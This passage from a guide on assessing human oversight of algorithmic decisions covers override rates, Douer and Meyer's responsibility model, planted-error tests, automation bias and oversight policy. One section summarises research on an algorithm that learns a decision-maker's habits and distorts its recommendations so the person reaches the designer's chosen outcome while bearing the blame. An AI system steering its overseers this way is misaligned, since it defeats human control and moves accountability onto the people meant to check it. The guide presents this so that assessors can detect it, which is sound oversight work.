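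A data owner is a named person who is responsible for the accuracy of a set of records that other people enter. The owner keeps the recording rules, checks samples and answers officials' questions. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) supports such appointments. It criticises the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 for reporting that information "was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which job to change to prevent another failure. Thompson recommends appointing specific people to monitor an organisation's structure and answer for defects they fail to address, even though this increases the number of people involved.

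Thompson wants these overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but acknowledges that these requirements can conflict. The person who best understands the job centre's recording habits probably works there and may be reluctant to criticise colleagues. The agency could leave the records with that person and ask someone outside the job centre to check a sample.

Owners need a correction procedure that reaches the original entry:

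1. The official marks the entry as disputed, and the agency suspends any action that depends on it.
2. The data owner checks the entry against the original evidence and replies by a fixed date.
3. If the entry is wrong, the owner corrects the original and notifies every organisation that received a copy.
4. The agency recalculates the score and reviews any decision that relied on the error.
5. The owner searches for other entries with the same cause.

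If the agency corrects only its own copy, the next import from the job centre may restore the error. The last step matters most when the same error affects several people. If one claimant discovers that the job centre wrote to an old address, the owner can look for everyone who moved before a letter went unanswered, including people who have not complained.

These measures take time. If each claim draws on 20 records and an official spends two minutes checking the history of each record, 1,000 flagged claims take about 667 hours. The software could reduce the work by highlighting copies and contradictions, so officials can concentrate on entries that might be wrong.

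Access to a source may also be more useful than a label that names it, and such access probably helped the hotline staff in Allegheny County. An agency could test whether provenance records help by giving them to a random half of its officials and comparing how many wrong entries each half finds.

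## Measuring how much the operator changes the outcome

An official may have the full file, know who recorded each entry and have the authority to depart from the score, yet never do so. The simplest way to check whether officials depart from the score is to calculate the override rate, which is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs the operator received. If officials at the benefits agency received 1,000 recommendations last year and departed from 20, the rate is 2 per cent.

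### Why the override rate misleads on its own

Suppose two of the agency's offices handle 1,000 recommendations each, and both report an override rate of 2 per cent. In the northern office, the software made 20 wrong recommendations and the officials overrode exactly those, so no final decision was wrong. In the southern office, the software made 200 wrong recommendations. The officials there overrode ten of them, along with ten correct ones, which left 200 wrong decisions, as many as if nobody had reviewed the files.

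Sometimes the best possible operator would never override the system. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli cheese factory where sensors report when any of 30 milk containers is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month a faulty sensor reports that a full container is empty, but 99.975 per cent of alerts are true. Operators estimated that they could correctly judge from memory whether a container was empty about nine times in ten. At that accuracy, even when an operator thinks the container still holds milk, the alert is right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

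Checking a container costs about 750 shekels in lost production if it is empty, and flushing a full one costs about 5,040. For an operator who doubts an alert, the expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for flushing. The operator should comply and flush every time, which gives an override rate of zero.

The rate can also count decisions that the system never influenced. Meyer cites a review of clinical decision support in which practitioners used the system in only 34.2 per cent of the events where they could have. If an official decides a claim without opening the recommendation and happens to reach the same result, the statistics count the recommendation as accepted.

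### What to record with it

The most useful additional measurement is the operator's own judgement before the output appears. Suppose officials record their decisions on 100 claims before seeing the system's recommendations. The recommendations match their decisions on 80 claims. On the other 20, they keep their own decision five times and switch 15 times. The override rate is 5 per cent, although the officials gave way in three-quarters of the disagreements. The rate would also have been 5 per cent if they had disagreed on only five claims and kept their own decision each time.

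This record lets the agency compare the officials alone, the software alone and the final decisions. According to Meyer, research has found fairly consistently that a person using a decision aid does no better than whichever of the two is better alone. If the agency finds the same, it may still want a reviewer who can be held accountable for the decision, but it should not justify the review on grounds of accuracy.

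The time an official spends on a case is easy to log but harder to interpret. An official who accepts a recommendation after ten seconds has not read a 40-page file, but one who kept the file open for ten minutes may have been doing something else, such as taking a phone call.

Written reasons for an override show whether the official had new information or weighed the same facts differently. The agency should also ask officials to explain a sample of acceptances, because accepting becomes the quicker choice if only overrides require an explanation.

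The later outcome shows whether an override was right. The agency also has to follow up a random sample of accepted recommendations, because all 190 errors that the southern office missed were in recommendations it had accepted.

### The responsibility model

Meyer notes that few systematic methods exist for quantifying human involvement. He and Nir Douer developed one, which they present in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They measure how much of the variation in outcomes remains unexplained once everything the system contributed is known, and treat that remainder as the operator's share.

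They measure variation by entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. For an outcome Z with possible values z, the entropy is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). A decision that goes either way equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy, H(Z | Y), is the average uncertainty left about Z when Y is known. The measure is:

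Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Y₁ to Yₘ are the data the system acquired, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selected. If the system only classifies a case and the operator makes the final decision X, the formula becomes:

Resp(X) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

A score of 0 means that the system's variables completely determine the outcome, so the operator adds nothing. A score of 1 means that the outcome is independent of the system's variables. If every case has the same outcome, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

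The model assumes that the operator and the system behave consistently over time and that a long enough record represents their behaviour. Officials who are still learning or who tire during the day do not behave consistently, so an assessor may have to calculate the score separately for different periods. The model also assumes no noise inside the system, so all the remaining uncertainty counts as the operator's.

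Douer and Meyer add stronger assumptions to predict a score before a system is in use. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the system is, and has evidence that is uncorrelated with the system's among cases with the same true state. In their calculations, the score drops below 0.2 when the system distinguishes cases more than twice as well as the operator and both weigh errors in the same way.

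### A worked case

Suppose the agency's software recommends paying 500 claims and stopping payment on another 500. Officials overrule 5 per cent of the recommendations of each kind.

| | Official pays | Official stops payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommends paying | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Software recommends stopping | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The outcomes are evenly split, so their total entropy is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining entropy is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. The score is therefore about 0.29.

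Officials changed 5 per cent of the outcomes, not 29 per cent. The score is higher than the override rate because entropy rises steeply when overrides are rare. With the same even split, an override rate of 1 per cent gives a score of 0.08, 10 per cent gives 0.47 and 50 per cent gives 1. The score falls again above 50 per cent. An official who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the decision.

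The choice of cases affects this score as much as it affects the override rate. In the earlier screening example, the software flagged 1,000 of 50,000 claims and staff cleared 400 of those. The score across all 50,000 claims is about 0.21. If the assessor included only the flagged claims, the software's output would be the same for every claim, so knowing it would remove no uncertainty about the outcome, and the score would be 1. An agency could make its staff appear fully responsible by leaving out the 49,000 claims that nobody opened.

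The score also does not distinguish a gate from a switch. Douer and Meyer point out that both can produce the same score when the model leaves out time. The score therefore does not reflect what happens to a backlog of unread files.

### Random and justified overrides

Suppose one official makes the 50 overrides in the table because claimants sent letters from hospital. Another rolls a 20-sided die for each claim and reverses the recommendation after rolling a 1. In the long run, both produce the same table and score 0.29. The calculation uses only recommendations and decisions, so it cannot distinguish overrides based on knowledge from random ones.

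Douer and Meyer set out to measure causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. They distinguish it from role responsibility (the person's assigned duties) and from legal and moral responsibility. The official with the die does affect the outcome, so the score is correct in this narrow sense. But Douer and Meyer also propose the score as a measure of how meaningful human involvement is, because they assume that meaningful involvement requires some causal responsibility. Under that assumption, a score near 0 is evidence that the operator adds little. A high score does not establish that the operator has control, because control requires more than causal influence.

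A score of 0 can also be misread. An official might never look at the software's recommendation but read the same tax records and always reach the decision it recommends. The official scores 0 because the model measures only the person's unique contribution, although removing the software would change nothing. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines a different quantity, the uncertainty left in an outcome after someone sets a variable instead of just observing it. If the recommendation has no effect on the official, setting it at random leaves the uncertainty about the decision unchanged. An agency could test this by showing officials randomly chosen recommendations on closed files, but not on live claims.

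We cannot use the entropy formula for a single past decision because one case does not reveal a distribution. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) replace it with one measure of how much the person contributed and another of how reasonable the action was. The first compares three estimates of the facts, based on the system's information alone, the person's alone, and both combined. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the greater the person's contribution. The second compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best available one.

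In a version of their numerical example about benefit claims, one claim in five is fraudulent, and the software has flagged the claim under review. The probability of fraud is 72 per cent based on the flag alone and 1 per cent based on the official's own evidence alone. A rational official who combines the two arrives at 8 per cent. A correct decision earns 10 points, stopping an honest claim loses 10 and paying a fraudulent one loses 20. The expected value is therefore −8.4 points for stopping the payment and 7.6 for paying.

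The official overrides the system and pays a claim that turns out to be fraudulent. The official's share of the information was 79 per cent, and the decision scores 1 for reasonableness, the maximum. A bad result would be expected in 8 per cent of such cases. An agency that judged the override only by its outcome would blame the official for a decision that was correct on the evidence.

The reasonableness score also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the units of the payoffs. In this example, the score for stopping the payment is almost 0. If the agency divided every payoff by ten, the official's choice would stay the same, but the score would rise to about 0.2. Assessors can compare scores only if they measure all payoffs on the same scale.

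### Measured and perceived responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model's predictions in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. In the first, 60 students acted as quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting items by judging the length of a rectangle. Defective items, 40 per cent of the total, tended to be longer. For half the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped a great deal, which made these students less accurate.

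Each student made 100 decisions with each of two systems. The accurate system caught 87 per cent of defects and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of good items, while the less accurate one caught 69 per cent and wrongly flagged 31 per cent. The table compares the score of an ideally rational inspector with the students' average.

| Student | System | Ideal score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
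| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap appeared when less accurate students worked with the accurate system. They relied too much on their own judgement and distinguished good items from defective ones less well than the system did alone. Their higher score therefore reflected more influence but worse decisions.

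In the second experiment, 30 students, all in the less accurate condition, used a system that distinguished items just as well but was set much more strongly to avoid missed defects. It wrongly flagged 65 per cent of good items. The students' measured score was 85 per cent with this system and 43 per cent with one set to match their priorities. Officials may likewise override software more often if they consider its threshold too strict, even if its ability to rank claims has not changed.

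After using each system, the students rated how far they had relied on it and whether they could have done as well without it. Their sense of their own contribution closely followed the measured score, with a correlation of 0.94 across the averages of six conditions. Those averages are weak evidence of how well any individual can judge their own influence. Perceived responsibility also depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what they had contributed. Most of the students were studying engineering, and they learned immediately whether each decision was right, whereas benefits officials rarely do.

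People who see only a bad result may judge responsibility differently. Douer and colleagues described a case to staff at the cheese factory in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator assigned little responsibility to the operator in the case. The shift supervisor assigned full responsibility, and a production worker and two managers gave similar ratings, although the model's score was 0. There was only one respondent for each job, so the answers illustrate the disagreement but don't show how common it is.

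In the story, the supervisor also had a reasonable argument that the operator could have called to ask, because the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier. The model compares only two options, flushing the container and inspecting it for 15 minutes. Adding a quick call as a third option could change the best action and the score.

### When an algorithm steers the person

An algorithm can determine the result even when the operator departs from nearly every recommendation. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) studies an algorithm that has information about how a particular decision-maker reacts to its recommendations. The algorithm can then select the recommendation that leads to the decision its designer wants.

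Recommendations and decisions are both numbers from 0 to 1. The algorithm knows all the features x of a case, while the judge uses only some of them, x′. The desired decision is f(x), and g(n, x′) is the decision the judge makes after receiving recommendation n. The algorithm has full control in a case if some n between 0 and 1 satisfies:

g(n, x′) = f(x)

At least one recommendation must lead the judge to make the desired decision. This condition always holds if the judge's possible responses cover the whole scale from 0 to 1. If a judge never goes above 0.6 for a certain group of applicants, no recommendation can produce a decision of 0.8 for one of them.

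Xu and Dean give the example of a loan manager who underestimates high probabilities of repayment. When the algorithm recommends n, the manager acts as if the probability were √n / (√n + √(1 − n)). If an applicant's true probability is 0.8 and the algorithm reports 0.8, the manager acts on 0.67. For the manager to act on 0.8, √(n / (1 − n)) must equal 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. So n / (1 − n) must be 16, which means the algorithm has to report 16/17, or about 0.94.

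An assessor would see that the manager's decision of 0.8 departed clearly from the recommendation of 0.94, and would find other departures in most of the manager's files. The manager would seem to exercise independent judgement, even though every decision was the one the designer wanted. The responsibility model handles this case better than the override rate because it gives the manager a score of 0 when the system's variables determine every outcome, as they do here.

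The algorithm can learn the judge's habits from past decisions, even if all its earlier recommendations were honest. This works only if the general form of the judge's rule is known and the past cases vary enough, for example by including two applicants who look alike to the judge but received different recommendations.

Xu and Dean prove what is possible under favourable conditions. They assume that the algorithm has exact information about the desired decision, and that the judge follows a fixed rule and has no private information, such as a claimant's stay in hospital. A judge who notices the manipulation can correct for it, and the algorithm then has to exaggerate further. When both adapt to each other and have different goals, the algorithm reveals only a range that contains the true value. If their goals differ enough, it gives the same recommendation for everyone, which is useless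 to the judge.

Such steering could correct a loan manager's excessive caution or a judge's prejudice. It could also let a designer pursue its own goals while the judge is held responsible for the decisions, which Xu and Dean call "accountability laundering". This resembles the agency laundering that Rubel and colleagues describe, but here the person shields the software's designer from blame. An assessor can look for accountability laundering by comparing the system's original estimate with the number it displays.

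### The smallest useful set of measures

An assessor needs six records to judge how much an operator changes the outcome:

1. A count of every combination of recommendation and decision, including cases that nobody opened. The override rate in each direction and the responsibility score both come from this table.
2. The operator's own decision before seeing the output, for a random sample of cases.
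3. The time the operator spent on each case and the records they opened.
4. The reason for each override and for a sample of acceptances.
5. The later outcome for random samples of overridden and accepted recommendations.
6. The system's original estimate, the recommendation on the screen and the software version.

The software can log most of this automatically. The second record takes the most staff time. If officials need ten minutes to decide a claim unaided, a sample of 200 takes about 33 hours.

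The assessor should calculate the results for each official as well as for the whole office. An office can have an override rate of 2 per cent because ten officials each override two recommendations in 100, or because one overrides 20 in 100 and the other nine override none. Managers should not turn individual rates into targets, because officials could meet them by overriding recommendations at random.

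## Testing whether operators catch the system's errors

An agency can test how many of the system's errors its officials would catch by giving them some recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many they reject. Logging every override is not enough, because the agency seldom learns which of the accepted recommendations were wrong.

### Running the test

The benefits agency can start with closed claims whose correct outcome it has established, for example through a full investigation or an appeal. It restores each file to its state at the time of the original decision and attaches a recommendation. Most of these recommendations should be correct, but some should wrongly recommend stopping an honest claim and others paying a fraudulent one.

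The software's own past mistakes are the best source of wrong recommendations for the test, because errors that staff invent may be too easy to notice. Each file should also contain, or lead to, evidence that contradicts the recommendation, such as a letter from a hospital. Otherwise, officials who reasonably accepted a recommendation because they could not have discovered the error would be wrongly counted as careless.

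Test files should arrive in the normal queue, with the normal screen and deadlines. Officials should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are tests. The software has to hold back every decision on a test file so that no claimant receives a letter about it.

The number of planted errors affects the result. If 2 per cent of live recommendations are wrong but 20 per cent are wrong during the test, officials will soon notice and check more carefully than usual. The agency could instead plant one error among the 100 recommendations each official handles in a week, which raises the error rate to about 3 per cent. Ten officials would then see 40 planted errors in four weeks.

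A second group of officials should decide the same cases without any recommendation. If 80 per cent of this group reach the right result, but only 50 per cent of the officials shown a wrong recommendation do, the recommendation has probably misled about three in ten. If both groups do equally badly, the errors are due to the difficulty of the cases.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Officials can catch more errors just by rejecting more recommendations overall, so the agency also has to count the correct recommendations they reject. In this example, two teams each review 400 recommendations, 40 of which are wrong.

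| | No review | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations missed | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 36 | 4 |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 52 | 28 |

The first team caught 60 per cent of the errors and the second only 40 per cent. But the first team also rejected 36 correct recommendations, and the agency would have made fewer mistakes without that team's review.

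Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that officials catch, and f the share of correct recommendations that they reject. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

When 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong and officials catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones, f, the share of correct recommendations they reject, has to stay below 6.7 per cent for review to remove more errors than it adds. When only 2 per cent are wrong, f has to stay below 1.2 per cent. Reviewing good software therefore reduces errors only if officials reject very few correct recommendations.

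The formula counts all mistakes as equally harmful. An agency that considers stopping an honest claim worse than paying a fraudulent one should report the two kinds of mistake separately and weight them differently.

Small samples limit what the agency can conclude. A team that catches 24 of 40 errors could have a long-run catch rate anywhere between about 45 and 75 per cent. An official's results on four planted errors provide almost no evidence of that person's ability, so the agency should report results by team.

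### Complacency, automation bias and distrust

An official may miss an error because they never looked for it. This can result from complacency, a decline in monitoring that sets in when a system has usually been right. According to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency is worse when operators have several tasks at once, because they focus on the manual work instead of monitoring the automated part.

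Automation bias can also affect officials who look at the file. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when an official pays a fraudulent claim that the software did not flag. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an official reads the hospital letter and stops the payment anyway.

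Distrust leads to the opposite mistake. In experiments on "algorithm aversion", people who had seen an algorithm make an error discounted its forecasts, even when it still did better than the human alternative. Other experiments found that lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person, an effect called "algorithm appreciation". *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reviews both lines of research.

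The test log can help separate these mechanisms. An official who accepted a wrong recommendation without opening the file was probably complacent. An official who opened the letter contradicting the recommendation and still accepted it shows automation bias. A rise in mistaken rejections after a well-known software failure suggests distrust. The agency needs to know the cause because a warning to be more sceptical might help complacent officials but make distrustful ones more so.

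### The control problem

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues call people's tendency to become complacent or over-reliant when supervising a reliable automated system the "control problem". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a decision because the computer makes it better than a person does, and then ask a person to check the computer.

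Zerilli and colleagues divide the problem into four difficulties. First, the operator may be unable to follow what the system is doing, especially when it works very fast. Second, the operator's attention lapses. Bainbridge reported that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Third, operators come to assume that the system is right. Fourth, they lose skills they no longer practise. The paper concentrates on the third difficulty, the operator's attitude.

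Its main claim is that operators become less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable but stays imperfect. They keep checking a system that often fails, but stop checking one that is almost always right and so miss its rare failures. The danger fades only when the system is so much better than a person that its remaining failures hardly matter. Experts are as vulnerable as novices, and training does little to help.

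The evidence comes mainly from aviation, shipping, driving and industrial process control. Zerilli and colleagues see no reason to expect machine learning to be different. That is plausible, although a benefits official handles one file at a time rather than watching a continuous display.

Results can improve even when officials become less vigilant. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and officials catch 60, leaving 40. A better system makes only 20 errors, and its less attentive officials catch four, leaving 16. The agency's decisions have improved, but it can no longer claim that its officials are an effective safeguard.

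Zerilli and colleagues suggest three ways round the problem. An organisation can use a visibly imperfect system if that system has information or methods people lack. It can divide the task so that software handles only the parts it does almost perfectly and people do the rest. Or it can wait to use a system until the system is clearly better than a person.

Their example of a divided task is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which receives about 2 million injury claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent. In 2018 it was planning software that could accept simple claims but not decline any. Staff would decide every claim the software did not accept, so nobody would have to monitor its output. As with the immigration systems that automate only approvals, nobody would be refused automatically, but the corporation would still need to check a sample of accepted claims for mistakes.

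Planted errors, known as catch trials, are also a possible remedy. Zerilli and colleagues consider them promising but want more research. They explain that catch trials keep operators alert by making a reliable system seem less reliable. The test therefore affects the vigilance it measures, and if an agency stops planting errors after a good result, its operators may become less vigilant than they were during the test.

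### Early experiments with scores and recommendations

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested whether people could tell when to rely on a risk score. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In one setting, 1,156 participants estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. In the other, 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew.

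Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to six groups. The first saw no score. The second saw the score, and the third saw it already filled in as the answer. The fourth made a prediction before seeing the score and could then revise that prediction. The fifth received an explanation of the score, and the sixth learned the true outcome after each prediction.

The researchers scored each prediction as 1 − (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who predicted a 30 per cent risk for a borrower who defaulted would score 0.51. The table gives the average scores for four of the conditions and for the algorithm.

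| | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score shown, outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Seeing the score made people more accurate, but the algorithm alone still did better. Explanations and pre-filled answers made no significant difference compared with showing only the score.

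Participants could not judge how well they or the algorithm were doing. In two of the loan conditions, more confident participants performed worse. Participants saw a score in ten combinations of setting and condition. In only one of these did they rely on the score more when it was more accurate, and in three they relied on it less when it was more accurate.

People also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, their predictions moved about halfway towards it for Black defendants but only 12 per cent of the way for white defendants. Asking people for a prediction before showing them the score reduced this gap by about four-fifths.

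After learning the first outcome, many participants unexpectedly began to predict 0 or 100 per cent, as if they had to guess whether the event would happen instead of estimating its probability. An agency that tells officials how each claim turned out could encourage the same habit. Officials might learn more from results for groups of similar claims.

Later work also supports judging first. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Deliberately wrong advice affected participants' judgements, particularly when they received it before forming their own.

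Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, examined whether people correct the worst recommendations. Their 292 participants, mostly students at a Swiss technical university, predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American pupils in a mathematics test. For each pupil, they received a recommendation from an algorithm or from another person. The researchers kept the two sources almost identical. By random assignment, 108 participants had to accept the recommendation and 184 could change it.

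Those who could change the prediction did so 63 per cent of the time. Their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for those who had to accept it. Those who could change it were nevertheless more confident in their predictions.

Sele and Chugunova classed a recommendation as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the truth, which covered the worst quarter of recommendations. Participants adjusted 60 per cent of the large errors and 64 per cent of the smaller ones. When they adjusted a large error, they changed it by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for a smaller one. The researchers conclude that the participants failed to act as an "emergency brake".

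The experiment's design explains some of this failure. Participants saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the algorithm used. If a pupil with a strong profile did badly on the day, the recommendation was far off, but nothing on the screen would have shown this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people add little when they have no information of their own, but weaker evidence about an official who can read a letter the software has not processed.

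### When the operators are experts

Hotline staff in Allegheny County had information of their own, and they noticed many of the scores that a software fault had made too low. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a later study there by Cheng and colleagues. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and the workers reduced it to 9 per cent.

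Professional experience does not guarantee that operators will catch the system's errors. Green cites research on a live facial recognition system in London, where police officers judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Officers comparing a face in a crowd with a photograph have little other information to check the match against, unlike the hotline staff. That difference may matter more than the operator's expertise, although no study cited here isolates its effect.

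The 2026 admissions experiment tested whether a score sways professionals who have a full file. The two models scored applicants from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for 73 per cent of them. Among those 14,305 people, admission was 0.42 percentage points more likely when the professionals saw the higher score rather than the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

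This result qualifies the laboratory findings, because experienced staff did not simply follow the number on the screen. The number could still have had a modest influence. The margin of error allows for an increase of up to about 1.1 percentage points in the admission rate, which would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter, since the college admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants.

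The experiment also did not test whether officers catch errors. The models predicted the college's own past decisions, and there was no correct answer to check either score against. The result could have been the same whether officers weighed every score carefully or ignored them all. A test with planted errors could distinguish these two cases, but only for decisions that have a right answer.

Two studies from 2025 also suggest that professionals can contribute to decisions made with a model. The child protection teams studied by Grimon and Mills and the university advisers studied by Schechtman and colleagues knew facts that the models did not use. The newer evidence therefore limits the earlier findings more than it contradicts them. People are poor at judging an output when they have nothing else to go on, but they sometimes do better when they can compare it with something else.

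### Do oversight policies legitimise bad systems?

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 require human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

His first objection is that people cannot do the job these policies give them. An agency can avoid a restriction on fully automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Letting people override the system does not help if they override outputs that were correct. Policies that ask for meaningful involvement expect operators to understand the system and not depend on it. In several experiments, however, explanations increased people's trust in incorrect outputs, and automation bias persisted after training.

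The second objection is that, if oversight does not work, a policy that requires it makes a faulty system look safe and moves the blame to junior staff. Green's example is Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the technology was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green considers the people who chose to use the technology more responsible than the officers who relied on it.

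He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

Cutts (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Supervising Automated Decisions*. Supervision can help make a tool fit for its purpose, but it cannot make up for using an unfit one. Cutts's solution is "gatekeeping", or deciding whether to allow a tool before anyone relies on it. Unlike Green, whose argument depends on how badly people perform as supervisors, Cutts would object to some tools even if supervisors were excellent.

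The difference is clearest in the Loomis case, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores if they also used their discretion. Green finds the ruling contradictory because a score that never changes a sentence is pointless, yet the court worried about scores that determine one. Cutts objects to the assessment's inputs, such as a defendant's family background and choice of friends. In Cutts's view, punishment should depend on what people have chosen to do, so judges should give such an assessment no weight. Telling them to treat it with caution would not solve that problem.

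For predictions about other matters, such as whether two DNA samples match, Cutts asks only for statistical testing. Decision-makers should not override a tool that is at least as accurate as people and distributes its errors at least as fairly. They should not use a worse tool at all, because they cannot individually repair its flaws case by case.

This choice between the tool and the person leaves out the possibility that operators improve on the tool by correcting some of its errors, as the second team did in the planted-error example. A test can show whether real officials are able to do this.

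Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is also too broad. He mentions the Allegheny study as an exception, and much of his other evidence comes from lay participants. He accepts that better design could improve oversight, but says it is an open question by how much. His demand for evidence does not depend on the broad claim. An agency that relies on human review to justify a system should be able to show how often reviewers catch the system's errors and how often they reject correct outputs.

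### What interface and job design achieve

Operators need both the motivation and the ability to do the work. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops with 12 people who had marked exams in computer science or psychology. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer.

Most of them began re-marking the answers themselves. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt useless. On reflection, they preferred to focus on answers where a mistake was likely or would matter most, such as those of students who had narrowly failed.

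The participants then designed screens on paper. Two of the four groups left out the "accept" and "reject" buttons beside each answer, because these encouraged people to mark everything again. Others added filters, the system's confidence, and a place to share odd answers with colleagues. Faas and colleagues used these ideas and research on job design to draw up 12 points for designers to consider, including varied work, a clear role and feedback on the effect of each intervention.

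Nobody tested whether the paper designs would help people find errors, and some could make errors harder to find. An official who starts with the cases in which the software is least confident may never reach the mistakes it made with high confidence. The researchers acknowledge that a friendly, human-like assistant might make the work more pleasant but also increase bias.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Each week, besides their teaching, the tutors reviewed at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and commented on the assistant's answers. They had enough time and freedom, but found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

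In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them, share them with one another, receive feedback on their comments and message students. They also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' earlier comments.

The filter made the work more interesting, and sharing created a sense of community. The tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered, because the assistant did not change continuously in response. They also gave contradictory feedback, and one tutor noticed having criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. The researchers conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but someone in charge has to decide what the assistant should do.

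The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks on the new interface, so it cannot show how common these problems are. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they found. Its finding about standards still matters for any planted-error test, because an agency cannot count missed errors until it has decided what an error is.

The evidence for changing the job itself is mixed. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000), people showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Adding a second reviewer is less promising, because people tend to try less hard when they share a monitoring task.

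The benefits agency could combine the better-supported measures by asking officials to record their own decision before they see the recommendation and telling them each month which software errors their rejections helped fix. It should make these changes for a randomly chosen half of its officials and plant the same errors in the recommendations both halves see. If the officials with the changes catch more errors than the others without rejecting more correct recommendations, the changes have worked.

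## Assessing predictive policing systems

Police software forecasts either where crime is likely or who is likely to commit or suffer it. PRECOBS forecasts where burglaries are likely, while DyRiAS and VioGén assess the risk of violence by a partner. A forecast about a place usually leads to a patrol, and several people handle the forecast before then. A forecast about a person may rest largely on one questionnaire, and it can lead to protection for a victim or the loss of a suspect's gun licence.

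### Forecasting burglaries with PRECOBS

PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System) comes from a private institute in Germany. It relies on the near-repeat theory, which holds that a burglary raises the risk of further burglaries nearby for a short time. Professional burglars, for instance, may return to a neighbourhood where they have already succeeded.

The program needs only police records of reported burglaries. It compares the time, exact location, type of target, burglar's method and damage in each record with two lists of criteria. Trigger criteria, such as particular methods of breaking in, suggest that the burglar will strike again nearby. Anti-trigger criteria suggest that the burglar will not. The use of a key, for example, may mean that the household knows the culprit. When the details fit the criteria, the program issues an alert for the surrounding area.

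It is hard to say whether PRECOBS learns. The program compares its past forecasts with the burglaries that followed and adds the confirmed near repeats to its data, so its output can change as the record grows. But it does not rewrite its if-then rules, which people wrote in advance. An assessor should record both facts, because a plain "yes" would group PRECOBS with machine-learning systems and a plain "no" would hide the influence of past forecasts on later ones.

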